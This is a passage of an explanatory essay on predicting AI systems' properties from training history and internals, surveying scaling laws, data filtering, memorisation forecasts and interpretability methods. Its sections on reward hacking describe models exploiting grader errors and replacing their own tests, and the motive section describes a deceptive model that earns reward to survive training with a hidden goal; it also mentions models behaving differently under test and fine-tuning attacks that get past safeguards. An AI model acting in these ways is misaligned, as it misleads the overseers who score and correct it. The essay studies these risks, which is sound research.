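# Predicting an AI system's properties from its training history and its internals together

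## What are the two ways of predicting an AI system's properties?

Most current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers design the procedure that sets the weights but do not write the resulting program themselves, and they can test that program on only a small share of the inputs it will receive in use. Anyone who wants to know how the system will act on untested inputs has to infer it.

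Besides test results, a model's training history and its internals can help predict its properties. Training-process analysis infers a model's properties from its training history, which is everything that went into producing it: the data and their order, the objective, the architecture, the settings and the random outcomes. Mechanistic interpretability infers how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its internals, which are its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces between input and output. Researchers disagree about what "mechanistic" means. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a narrow technical sense, which requires a causal claim, from a broad sense, which covers any exploration of a model's internals. The broad sense is more useful for prediction, because a measurement of the internals that only correlates with behaviour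 can still be used to forecast it.

### How a network gets its weights

A new network outputs noise, because its weights start as random numbers. A language model in training reads a passage, guesses the next word and receives a score, the loss, for how far off the guess was. An algorithm, in its classic form stochastic gradient descent, then works out for every weight which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. In symbols:

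θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. It takes trillions of these small adjustments before a model responds fluently to text it has never seen, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra.

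During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose beforehand, such as the step size or the number of layers. After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as one of helpful answers to questions.

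In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can specify the architecture, data, task and learning rule exactly and record every weight and gradient during training. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Outsiders, however, also lack access to much of this information. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely get to examine more than one training run of a large model. Researchers therefore rely on public collections such as Pythia, a family of language models whose makers released both the checkpoints and the training text.

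### What is worth predicting

Developers can already use scaling laws (curves that researchers fit to earlier training runs) to predict a model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that laboratories plan their runs this way. But loss is an average, so two models with the same loss can differ in most of the ways that matter to their users.

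A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. Many rules can fit the same training data, and a model's rule of generalisation is the one it applies to out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from that data. A disposition is a tendency, such as flattering the user or refusing certain requests. An objective is an outcome that a model's behaviour works to bring about across many situations, though a model may not have one. Tests can prove that a capability is present but never that it is absent. They are less useful for identifying objectives, because a deceptive model, one that models the training process and aims to pass it, would look in every test like a model that shares its developers' aims. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, was considering that problem when he proposed using both kinds of evidence in 2022.

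*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives further reasons why test scores predict poorly. Test questions leak into the training text. Some models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Two models with identical outputs may also compute them in very different ways, one using features that will still work in other settings and the other using a brittle shortcut.

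An example shows what each approach can do about a shortcut. Suppose a water company trains two networks to sort customers' emails into urgent and routine. In the archive it trains them on, nearly everyone who reported an emergency used exclamation marks, and hardly anyone else did. The networks have the same architecture and training set, and differ only in their random seed. Both get 97 per cent right on test emails from the same archive. Network A has learned to respond to content, such as burst mains and flooded cellars, while network B responds to exclamation marks. A customer then writes, without any exclamation marks, that water is running down the wall behind her fuse box. Network A marks the email urgent and network B marks it routine.

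An analyst of the training process studies how the networks were trained, without examining their internals. She sees that both rules fit the archive almost equally well, and she knows that networks tend to learn simple statistical patterns before complex ones, so she predicts that networks trained this way will often learn the punctuation rule. By training twenty more networks with new seeds, she can estimate how often this happens, say thirteen times in twenty. But she still can't tell which rule network A follows, because the histories of A and B differ only in the seed, and she can't predict from a seed which rule a network will learn.

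Her colleague in interpretability finds a unit in each network that becomes active at exclamation marks, and he silences it. Network A sorts almost as well as before, while network B sorts much worse, which suggests that B relies on the unit and A does not. The test is not conclusive, because a network can have a backup route that takes over when the main one is silenced. A real network also has a great many units that track different things, so he needed the archive to know that this one was worth testing.

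Silencing the unit is an example of ablation: removing or neutralising a component to see how behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues describe the rest of the standard kit:

- A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or sometimes a single unit, that tracks a recognisable property. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.
- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. It shows that the information is there and leaves open whether the network uses it. A probe for exclamation marks could succeed on both A and B.
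- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An analyst can browse the dictionary for properties that nobody thought to probe for.
- A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, such as the route in network B from punctuation to the verdict "urgent".

### From history to weights to behaviour

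The two approaches study different points on one causal chain. Write H for the complete training history, θ for the final weights, x for an input and r for the random draws that a language model makes when it picks its words. Then

θ = T(H) and y = f(x, θ, r)

where T is the training process, f is the running network and y is the output. History affects behaviour only through the weights. So a person who could read the weights completely, in the sense of knowing what f does with every possible x, would gain nothing from the history:

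P(y | x, θ, H) = P(y | x, θ)

Since H includes the seed, a person who could work through T and then f in full would also know everything about the model from H alone, without inspecting it.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on a given email and see what it does. They can't do this for inputs that nobody has thought of or can safely stage, so having the weights is still far from reading them in this sense.

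For a large model, we can neither simulate the training run in full nor read the weights completely. A full simulation would mean repeating the run, with as much compute as the original. Barez and colleagues observe that an analysis of the weights often identifies one causal pathway without settling whether others contribute. They also note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behaviours people worry about unfold over many. A real analyst therefore has only a partial reading, g(θ), for which the equation no longer holds in general. P(y | x, g(θ), H) can differ from P(y | x, g(θ)), because the history may carry information about what g leaves out. Internals can likewise fill gaps in partial knowledge of the history. Some methods also work backwards from the model to its history. Influence functions, for example,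 estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour.

This formal case for combining the approaches is weak. It shows that there is room for help, but not how much. The two partial readings could also easily miss the same thing. For example, if nobody at the water company notices the exclamation marks, neither analyst looks for them.

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a forum post on experiments with toy language models, raises the possibility that a dangerous behaviour could end up in a form that inspecting the final network would not expose, even with generous access. If so, examining the training run may be a better way to catch it. This is a conjecture about future systems, not a finding.

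### Internals in the light of their development

Saphra made the best-known argument for bringing training history into interpretability in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. The title is her name for the habit of looking only at a model's final state. In her example from biology, Europeans for centuries saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick as a gracious host, until an account of how the cuckoo's role evolved showed that the bird was being tricked. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's claim that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution.

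A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but is idle now. It may be a side effect that never did anything, or it may have been needed for a later structure to develop, as light sensing was for the eye. An analyst who sees only the finished network can mistake any of these for a working part.

Her favourite example is the selective neuron. Image classifiers contain neurons that become strongly active for one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, performance improved, which suggests that the network does not need them to recognise that class. Biderman and colleagues cite later work explaining that the selectivity is left over from early training. Ablating the neurons in the finished network would not necessarily have revealed this. A neuron can interact so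 strongly with the rest of the model that switching it off does damage whatever its function is. Ablation also puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, so erratic behaviour there is weak evidence of what the neuron does.

The case does show that a feature's presence, even when conspicuous, doesn't prove that the model uses it. It less clearly supports watching training, since the decisive evidence came from intervening in it. Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions, and writes that some claims need no history at all, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present. She asks only that researchers run the same analysis on several checkpoints instead of one. According to teaching material from the Bau Lab, which studies the internals of neural networks, tracking a probe's accuracy across checkpoints shows when a concept becomes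 readable, and tracking the effect of an ablation shows when a component becomes necessary.

In her own research, for example, she and her coauthors fine-tuned text classifiers with many random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by regions of higher loss. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that were still moving towards the other. They needed the training checkpoints to tell which explanation was right, because the finished models were not enough. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over to the better cluster.

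Saphra also applies the argument to prediction. Finding a neuron that raises the amount of French in a model's output explains how the model produces French, but she told Quanta Magazine that forecasting what the model will do later requires knowing why it came to work that way. This seems right for a model that is still changing, or for the next model produced by the same process. It is too strong for a finished model with fixed weights, because its behavior could be predicted from a good enough account of how it works.

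In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues turned a similar idea into a research programme, and acknowledged that Saphra had proposed much the same. They study phase transitions, which are stretches of training in which a network's structure changes abruptly. They use mathematics from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of learning machines such as neural networks. They hoped to explain a trained network one transition at a time, as an embryologist explains a body through the key steps of its growth. In practice, they aimed to detect when structure changes and locate the change in a subset of the weights, so that researchers would know when and where to apply other tools. Ideally, developers could stop a training run as a dangerous capability began to form.

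Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that this could fail in several ways. Most structure might form gradually, without transitions. Transitions might happen almost constantly, or each might involve most of the network. Understanding the individual transitions might also not be enough to understand the whole network. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, later reviewed the post favourably but wrote that singular learning theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, which nobody can compute at this scale, and that its link to gradient descent has not been established. She would also have focused on generalisation, whether or not it involved phase transitions.

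Simon and colleagues expect the study of training and interpretability to play different roles. They want a physics of training that makes quantitative predictions, though it would be too low-level to determine what a feature means. Interpretability would be the biology, which covers meaning in more detail but has so far been mostly qualitative.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, extended the argument in 2026 from interpretability to AI research as a whole. They write that models are snapshots of processes that unfold over time, yet the usual response to a bad behaviour is to patch the finished model. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 answered prompts like "CEO" with mostly white men, OpenAI secretly appended words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures without removing the model's bias.

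Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by three abilities, each harder than the last. The first is to predict a property of a model from its training setup, before the run finishes and preferably before it begins. The second is to intervene when a run is heading somewhere undesirable, for instance by rebalancing the data before a bias sets in. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance, which hardly anyone can do yet. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in United States labour statistics. Setting the share of women in the training data to that rate is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that gives the result.

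They add that the three abilities are signs of understanding, not the goal. A researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a recipe by searching through enough configurations, without understanding anything. This matters less to someone who only wants the prediction, but only up to a point. A fitted curve works while new models resemble the ones it was fitted to, but nothing in the curve shows when they no longer do.

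### The case against needing a theory

Large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes have produced systems that work, and keep improving them, so the most common objection is that engineering needs no predictive theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach has succeeded, but argue that its success is local. They say that without predictive theories nobody can anticipate failures, fixes do not reliably carry over, and success at one scale is a limited guide to the next.

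Other sceptics doubt that any theory of deep learning is possible, because networks are too complex and training too random. The reply is that rough regularities, such as scaling laws, already constrain what to expect, and that scientists use statistics to handle randomness in thermodynamics and genetics. A related doubt is that low-level theories miss the high-level behaviour people care about. In response, Simon and colleagues grant that deep learning needs something like a psychology as well as a physics and a biology. A newer view is that AI systems should do the research and that humans need not understand the results. Biderman and colleagues answer that this only speeds up the production of artefacts whose failures remain poorly understood.

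The objection from safety work is harder to dismiss, because developers are releasing systems now and users would be unprotected while waiting for a science of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that patches are often necessary, but call recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) a direct result of patching. They do little to demonstrate this. To make the case, they would need a model that is safe because of how its training was designed, and that resists attacks which defeat a patched model.

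Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with filtered data that may be the closest thing to a design success. The experimenters trained three models of 6.9 billion weights each on differently filtered versions of a dataset, and showed that filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge used as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. Biderman and colleagues count this work among the more robust methods they hope for. But it could equally be credited to engineering, since the experimenters needed a good filter and no theory of how a network learns.

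## What can training history predict, and what does it miss?

The most reliable predictions from training history are forecasts of average loss, followed by claims about knowledge missing from the training data. Forecasts of particular behaviours are less reliable. Inferences about a model's motives are the least reliable, because training rewards a model for what it does, whatever its reasons.

### Average loss

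A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights and training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that an infinitely large model with unlimited text would still have, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data.

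For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, it gives 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the second run needs a hundred times as much computation as the first. Developers can use the formula to estimate the second run's loss before starting it. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, laboratories also compare the loss with the predicted curve during a run, because a deviation is an early sign that something has gone wrong.

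The forecast can be good even when the formula's constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reanalysed the same experiments and concluded that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their constants differ substantially (the exponent on D is 0.37 instead of 0.28), yet they predict losses of 2.53 and 2.13 for the two models above. The two fits therefore give nearly the same loss for the larger model but different estimates of how much of that loss more data would remove.

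### Knowledge missing from the data

A model can't recall a fact if it never read that fact and can't work it out from what it did read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning in their filtered-data experiment with three models of 6.9 billion weights. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons and would still lack it after an attacker fine-tuned them.

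The experimenters trained three models on 550 billion tokens each, of which the last 50 billion were richer in instructions and specialist text. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and the other two on data passed through a two-stage filter. A language model listed technical terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology, and the filter flagged training documents containing at least two of them. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strong version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. The weak version used the classifier only in the last phase of training.

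The experimenters tested the models with questions about facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of four answers, so they had to prepare the questions carefully. In a version that showed the model one answer at a time, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects were not noticeably lower. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still substantially resisted this training. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

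This is strong evidence that missing training data can predict gaps in what a model remembers, but we can infer little from those gaps about what the model can do with a search engine. When the experimenters put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one did. An attacker who combined such passages with fine-tuning got past every defence they tried.

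In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting the filtered models to know even less, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text with a biological flavour helped the models guess, which would be a fault in the test. Still, they had the complete training data and a sensible theory, and they predicted the wrong direction of the effect. Data can also pass on traits without mentioning them. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model acquires another model's preferences from outputs that have no visible connection with them.

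### The order in which patterns appear

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which is called simplicity bias. Biderman, Khan and colleagues collect the evidence for it. In one line of work, networks first learned how the average inputs of each class differ, then how pairs of input values vary together, and later more complex statistics. Language models show a similar sequence. Very early in training, their predictions reflect how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, then three-word patterns. This order holds across model sizes and architectures.

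Researchers can test whether a network learns simpler statistics first by using artificial data that matches the real data only in those statistics. The network's loss on the artificial data first falls, then rises as the network comes to depend on patterns that this data lacks. The effect may extend well beyond text. OpenFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to learn the dimensions of space one after another, and its early predictions look like flattened versions of its final ones.

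Nobody has settled which kind of simplicity matters. One theory defines simplicity by the statistics of the data, and another by how rapidly the learned function varies. Biderman, Khan and colleagues raise the possibility that networks just learn whatever occurs disproportionately often, and that common patterns happen to be simple.

The order of learning helps a forecaster rule out outcomes more than it helps predict the final one. It suggests that the water company's networks will learn the punctuation rule early, but it doesn't show whether they will later drop it, which depends on how often the archive penalises the rule.

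### Which texts a model will memorise

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word, which is a problem when the text contains private information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict with little compute which passages a large model would memorise. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

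The study used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order, and tested two ways to forecast which passages the largest model, with 12 billion weights, would memorise. The first predicted that it would memorise the same passages as a smaller model. The second predicted that it would finish training with the same passages memorised as it had partway through. Precision is the share of forecast passages that the finished model memorised, and recall is the share of its memorised passages that the forecast included. The compute shares below are calculated from the models' sizes and the amount of text they had been trained on.

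| Forecast based on | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million weights | under 1% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Finished model, 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 12-billion model, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 12-billion model, middle checkpoint | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 12-billion model, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

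High precision means that a warning is nearly always right, so if even a tiny model has memorised someone's address, the large one almost certainly will too. But a developer with private data to protect mainly needs high recall, because a missed passage can mean training an expensive model that leaks it. Recall becomes good only after the developer has spent most of the budget. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues called their results largely negative.

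In the figures above, at 58 per cent of the compute, the smaller finished model had a recall of 0.80 and the checkpoint had 0.71. These results don't support the claim in Biderman, Khan and colleagues' 2026 position paper that the 2023 study showed intermediate checkpoints to be better predictors than smaller finished models. The comparison is rough, because the checkpoint analysis covered only the passages the model had read earliest, but it gives no reason to prefer checkpoints at equal compute.

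Other researchers have since replicated the study and learned more about why its main question is hard to answer, but the question is still open. The first experiments on Pythia suggested that a passage's position in the training order made no difference, but better methods later showed that models memorise more of the text that comes late in training. Models also seem to memorise most readily between 10 and 20 per cent of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. Some passages that a model appears to have memorised after one exposure are templates, which it can fill in without having stored them.

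Prediction is easier once the model exists. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a small network can predict whether a given token is memorised with about 80 per cent accuracy, using the trained model's embeddings and output statistics. This does not help a developer decide whether to start a training run, and predicting memorisation is easier for single tokens than for whole passages.

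### Abilities that appear suddenly

A smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the total loss fell steadily while the model gained individual skills in jumps, which the researchers could see only after splitting the loss by type of example. Sudden changes can also appear between models of different sizes. On some tests, all small models guess at random and only models above a certain size start to succeed. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Because the small models' scores are flat, extrapolating from them cannot predict these abilities.

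Some of the sudden jumps in AI capabilities come from how tests are scored. A test that accepts only a perfect answer gives no credit for getting closer, and critics of the idea of emergence have argued that smoother measures would remove the jumps. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a smoother measure on two standard tests and still found jumps.

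They also found a way to see an ability coming. When they fine-tuned a model on examples of a task, the ability appeared at a weaker stage of the model's development than it did with prompting alone, and more examples moved it earlier still. They described a model's strength by its loss L and its score on the task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing and A is how steeply performance improves. E is the emergence point: the score stays at B until the loss falls below E. They then modelled how E depends on n, the number of fine-tuning examples:

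E(n) = k × (log n)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting the formula to many small fine-tuning runs. Suppose an ability emerges at a loss of 2.43 with 4,000 examples, 2.29 with 1,000 and 2.15 with 250. Each time the number of examples drops to a quarter, the emergence point falls by 0.14. Extending this pattern to five examples, about as many as fit in an ordinary prompt, gives an emergence point of about 1.76. The forecaster can then use a scaling law to work out how large a model must be to reach that loss.

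Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests, including school mathematics problems, with open models of up to 13 billion weights. They predicted the loss at which an ability emerges to within 0.1, and often much more closely, in some cases using models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to emerge. But an error of 0.1 can correspond to a large difference in compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 10 billion weights would need over five times the compute to lower its loss by that much. Losses on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the method's largest errors may be as big as how far ahead it can predict.

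According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, later work has extended prediction to only some other benchmarks. More fundamentally, the method of Snell and colleagues requires someone to supply examples of the task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Reward hacking

Some behaviours develop during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores by exploiting the grader's mistakes instead of doing the intended task.

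In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict reward hacking from measurements taken during the training run. The models were about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Abahana compared their replies to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, which yielded 1,920 transitions from one reply to the next. A transition counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the score from an outside judge, a version of Claude, fell. Abahana then used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict these transitions from what was known beforehand, such as the earlier scores, the length and repetitiveness of the reply, and how far the language model had drifted from its starting point.

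The regression reached an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The regression is less useful in practice than you might expect from that score, because only 6.6 per cent of the test transitions were reward hacking. It caught 79 per cent of them, but five out of six of its alarms were false. Abahana compared it only with the base rate and a random forest, another standard method, which reached 0.81. The same prompts and training runs also appeared in both the fitting and test data, so the result doesn't show that the forecast would work on a new run.

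Some of the regression's success may simply reflect how much room the scores had to move. It relied most on the judge's previous score, and predicted more hacking when that score was high and the previous reward was low. A high score has more room to fall and a low reward has more room to rise, which alone would produce transitions that fit the definition of hacking. A baseline using only the previous score and reward would have shown how much the other measurements add.

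Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made a more specific forecast and recorded it before training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, with another language model as judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce one of these tricks only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model tries each trick by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers in each training step, a trick that the model uses in 2 per cent of answers and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick with rates of 0.5 and 90 per cent is rewarded about once, so the forecast is that the model will exploit the first trick sooner.

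In all 12 of the main runs where a model exploited a trick, the product of the two rates correctly predicted which trick the model would exploit first. The judge's error rate alone did so in six. For the easier question of whether a model would exploit a given trick at all, the error rate was nearly as good as the product, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.974. The forecast covers only the first trick, and in several runs a trick that the judge accepted more often later displaced it.

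However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks by first fine-tuning the starting model on data that contained them. Before that, the model used a trick in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for hacking to develop. Their experiment is a good test of how training selects among known tricks, but it is less informative about a run in which the model comes up with its own. Even measuring how often a model attempts a rare exploit is hard. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated this by steering a model towards exploits and correcting for the steering, but early in training its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

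A developer may also want to know when hacking will take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied coding problems in which a model could hack, for example by replacing the tests of its own program. They built a simulator that stores, for each problem, the chances of a correct answer, a hack or anything else. At each simulated step it draws some answers and adjusts the chances, including those for other problems, since a hack rewarded on one problem spreads. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict when hacks would make up half the answers of a model with 4 billion.

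Across eight training recipes, the simulator's typical error in predicting the onset of hacking was 11.3 per cent. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs of each recipe to predict the typical onset in five others, the error was 23.5 per cent. Runs of the same recipe evidently vary so much that a few of them predict others poorly. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner, because the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem also mattered. The experimenters used the simulator to help choose problem orderings that nearly doubled the time before hacking took over. But the simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector for the hack, so it can only predict when a failure that its users already know about will begin.

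### Which motives would have earned the reward?

For a more capable system, the worry is less about a particular trick than about what the system is trying to achieve. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to reason about this in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025). They treat a motive as a pattern inside the network that favours actions leading to some outcome. Patterns whose actions earn reward gain influence over the model, and the others lose it. In simplified form, their causal graph is

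motive → actions in training → task results → reward → influence in deployment → later results in the world

A model can act the same way in training for different reasons. Suppose a model writes programs and receives a reward when they pass a set of tests. It might aim to write programs that work, or it might aim for the reward and write working programs to get it. It might be deceptive, with a goal it can achieve only after release, and earn reward to get through training with that goal intact. Or it might have no overall aim, only habits that together score well. As long as the tests are accurate, all four models produce working programs.

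Bayes's rule shows what the training record can contribute. For two motives M₁ and M₂ and a record R,

P(M₁ | R) / P(M₂ | R) = [P(R | M₁) / P(R | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

If both motives would have produced the same record, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the analyst's odds don't change. The odds then depend entirely on prior judgements, such as which motive is simpler for a network to represent or more like the motives of characters in its training text. People disagree sharply about these judgements, and more training of the same kind won't settle the disagreement.

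Training history helps predict a model's motives when different motives would have led to different behaviour during training. If some of the tests contain a bug, a model motivated to write working programs will sometimes give up reward that a reward-seeking model would take. Training then favours the reward-seeking model, so a developer who knows that the tests had many bugs has reason to worry that the model seeks reward. Lyu and colleagues base their forecast on the same logic, but with measured rates in place of motives. Their experiment also illustrates that selection can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, a condition that applies to motives too.

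Mallen and Shlegeris offer a framework for organising arguments, but nobody has tested it as a forecasting method on large models. It is most useful for showing that good behaviour throughout training is not by itself evidence for good motives over other motives that would have produced equally good behaviour.

### One recipe, different models

The training recipe may not determine which rule a model learns, even when the rules are simple. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "The cat that has eaten will sleep" becomes "Will the cat that has eaten sleep?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Has the cat that eaten will sleep?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, so only new kinds of sentence could show which one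 a model had learned.

Which rule a model learned depended on the other sentences in the data. Models tended to learn the correct rule when many of those sentences had a clause in the middle, as the cat sentence does, and the crude one when the sentences were simpler. With a mixture, the outcome depended on the random seed, and many runs never settled on one rule. So an analyst who knows the data can predict the rule at either extreme. For a mixture, she can at best predict how often models will learn each rule, like the analyst at the water company who retrains the network twenty times.

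Larger experiments have found less variation between training runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of five Pythia models, with between 14 million and 410 million weights, using nine new seeds for each. Test scores, the linguistic information in the models' activations and the phases of training were mostly consistent across seeds. Training became unstable in a few outlier runs.

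The two findings are compatible because *PolyPythias* mostly measured properties that a large body of text determines, while Qin and colleagues chose a question that their data left open. Seeds seem to matter most when several rules fit the data about equally well, which is also when a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hardest to predict. Neither study covers models close to the size of those in commercial use, which few organisations could afford to train ten times.

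### Missing records

All these methods need records that outsiders rarely have. When Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues began their work on memorisation, they found only four families of language models whose training data they could obtain. Some of these had too few checkpoints, and only Pythia met their needs. Even with complete records, running a model once over all its training text takes about a third of the compute needed to train it, so they tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence.

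Missing training data is fairly strong evidence that a model lacks the corresponding knowledge, but limited public information about training data makes this inference harder to apply to most commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training text, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked that the filter had worked.

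## What can a model's internals predict, and what do they miss?

An analyst who has a model's weights can study its internals even if the developer has released no training records. The clearest successes come from tasks where researchers already knew how the model reaches its answers and wanted to know whether it would use the same method on unusual inputs. Internals are much weaker evidence about what a model lacks, and a feature or circuit that looks meaningful can be misleading.

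### From a finding to a prediction

A finding about a model's internals yields a prediction when it implies how the model will respond to an untested input. At the water company, silencing a unit suggested that network B relies on exclamation marks. If so, B should mark "Thanks so much!!!" as urgent and a calm report of a burst main as routine. The analyst can write down both predictions, run the network and compare. If B marks the calm report as urgent, it also relies on something he missed.

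Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did something similar with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. One of their tasks uses sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob were working at the library. Bob decided to give a book to". The model has to output the name that appears only once, which is Alice. Earlier research had found that language models solve this partly by computing a position, namely whether the name they need is the first or the second of the pair. The method then works as follows:

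1. The researchers take ordinary sentences that the model completes correctly and search its activations for a small set of directions that carry the position. They check a candidate by transplanting it. They copy the activations along those directions from the Alice sentence, where the position is "first", into a run on "Then, Carol and David were working at the school. Carol decided to give a pen to". The model would normally answer David. If the directions carry the position, it should now answer Carol, the first name in its own sentence.
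2. They give the model an unusual input, such as a sentence about the poets Ouyang Xiu and Li Qingzhao with their names in Chinese characters. Suppose Li Qingzhao gives the book and the model answers Ouyang Xiu.
3. They work out what the mechanism implies. Ouyang Xiu is the first name, so if the model used its usual mechanism, the position in its activations should be "first". Transplanting it into the run about Carol and David should again change the answer to Carol.
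4. They repeat the transplant with many ordinary sentences and count how often the answer is the one that the mechanism implies.

The result is a score for the model's answer to the unusual input:

score = (1/k) × Σ 1[aᵢ = mᵢ]

Here k is the number of ordinary sentences, aᵢ is the model's answer to sentence i after the transplant, and mᵢ is the answer the mechanism implies. The bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. If 47 of 50 answers match, the score is 0.94, and the researchers predict that the model's answer about the poets is correct. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer some other way and is more likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation.

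The researchers use the model's internals to predict whether its answer to an unusual input is right, without looking at an answer key. This is a prediction in a limited sense, because they have already run the model on that input and seen its answer. It could be valuable when nobody knows the right answer, but it doesn't show what the model would do with an input nobody has thought of.

### How well the method predicts errors

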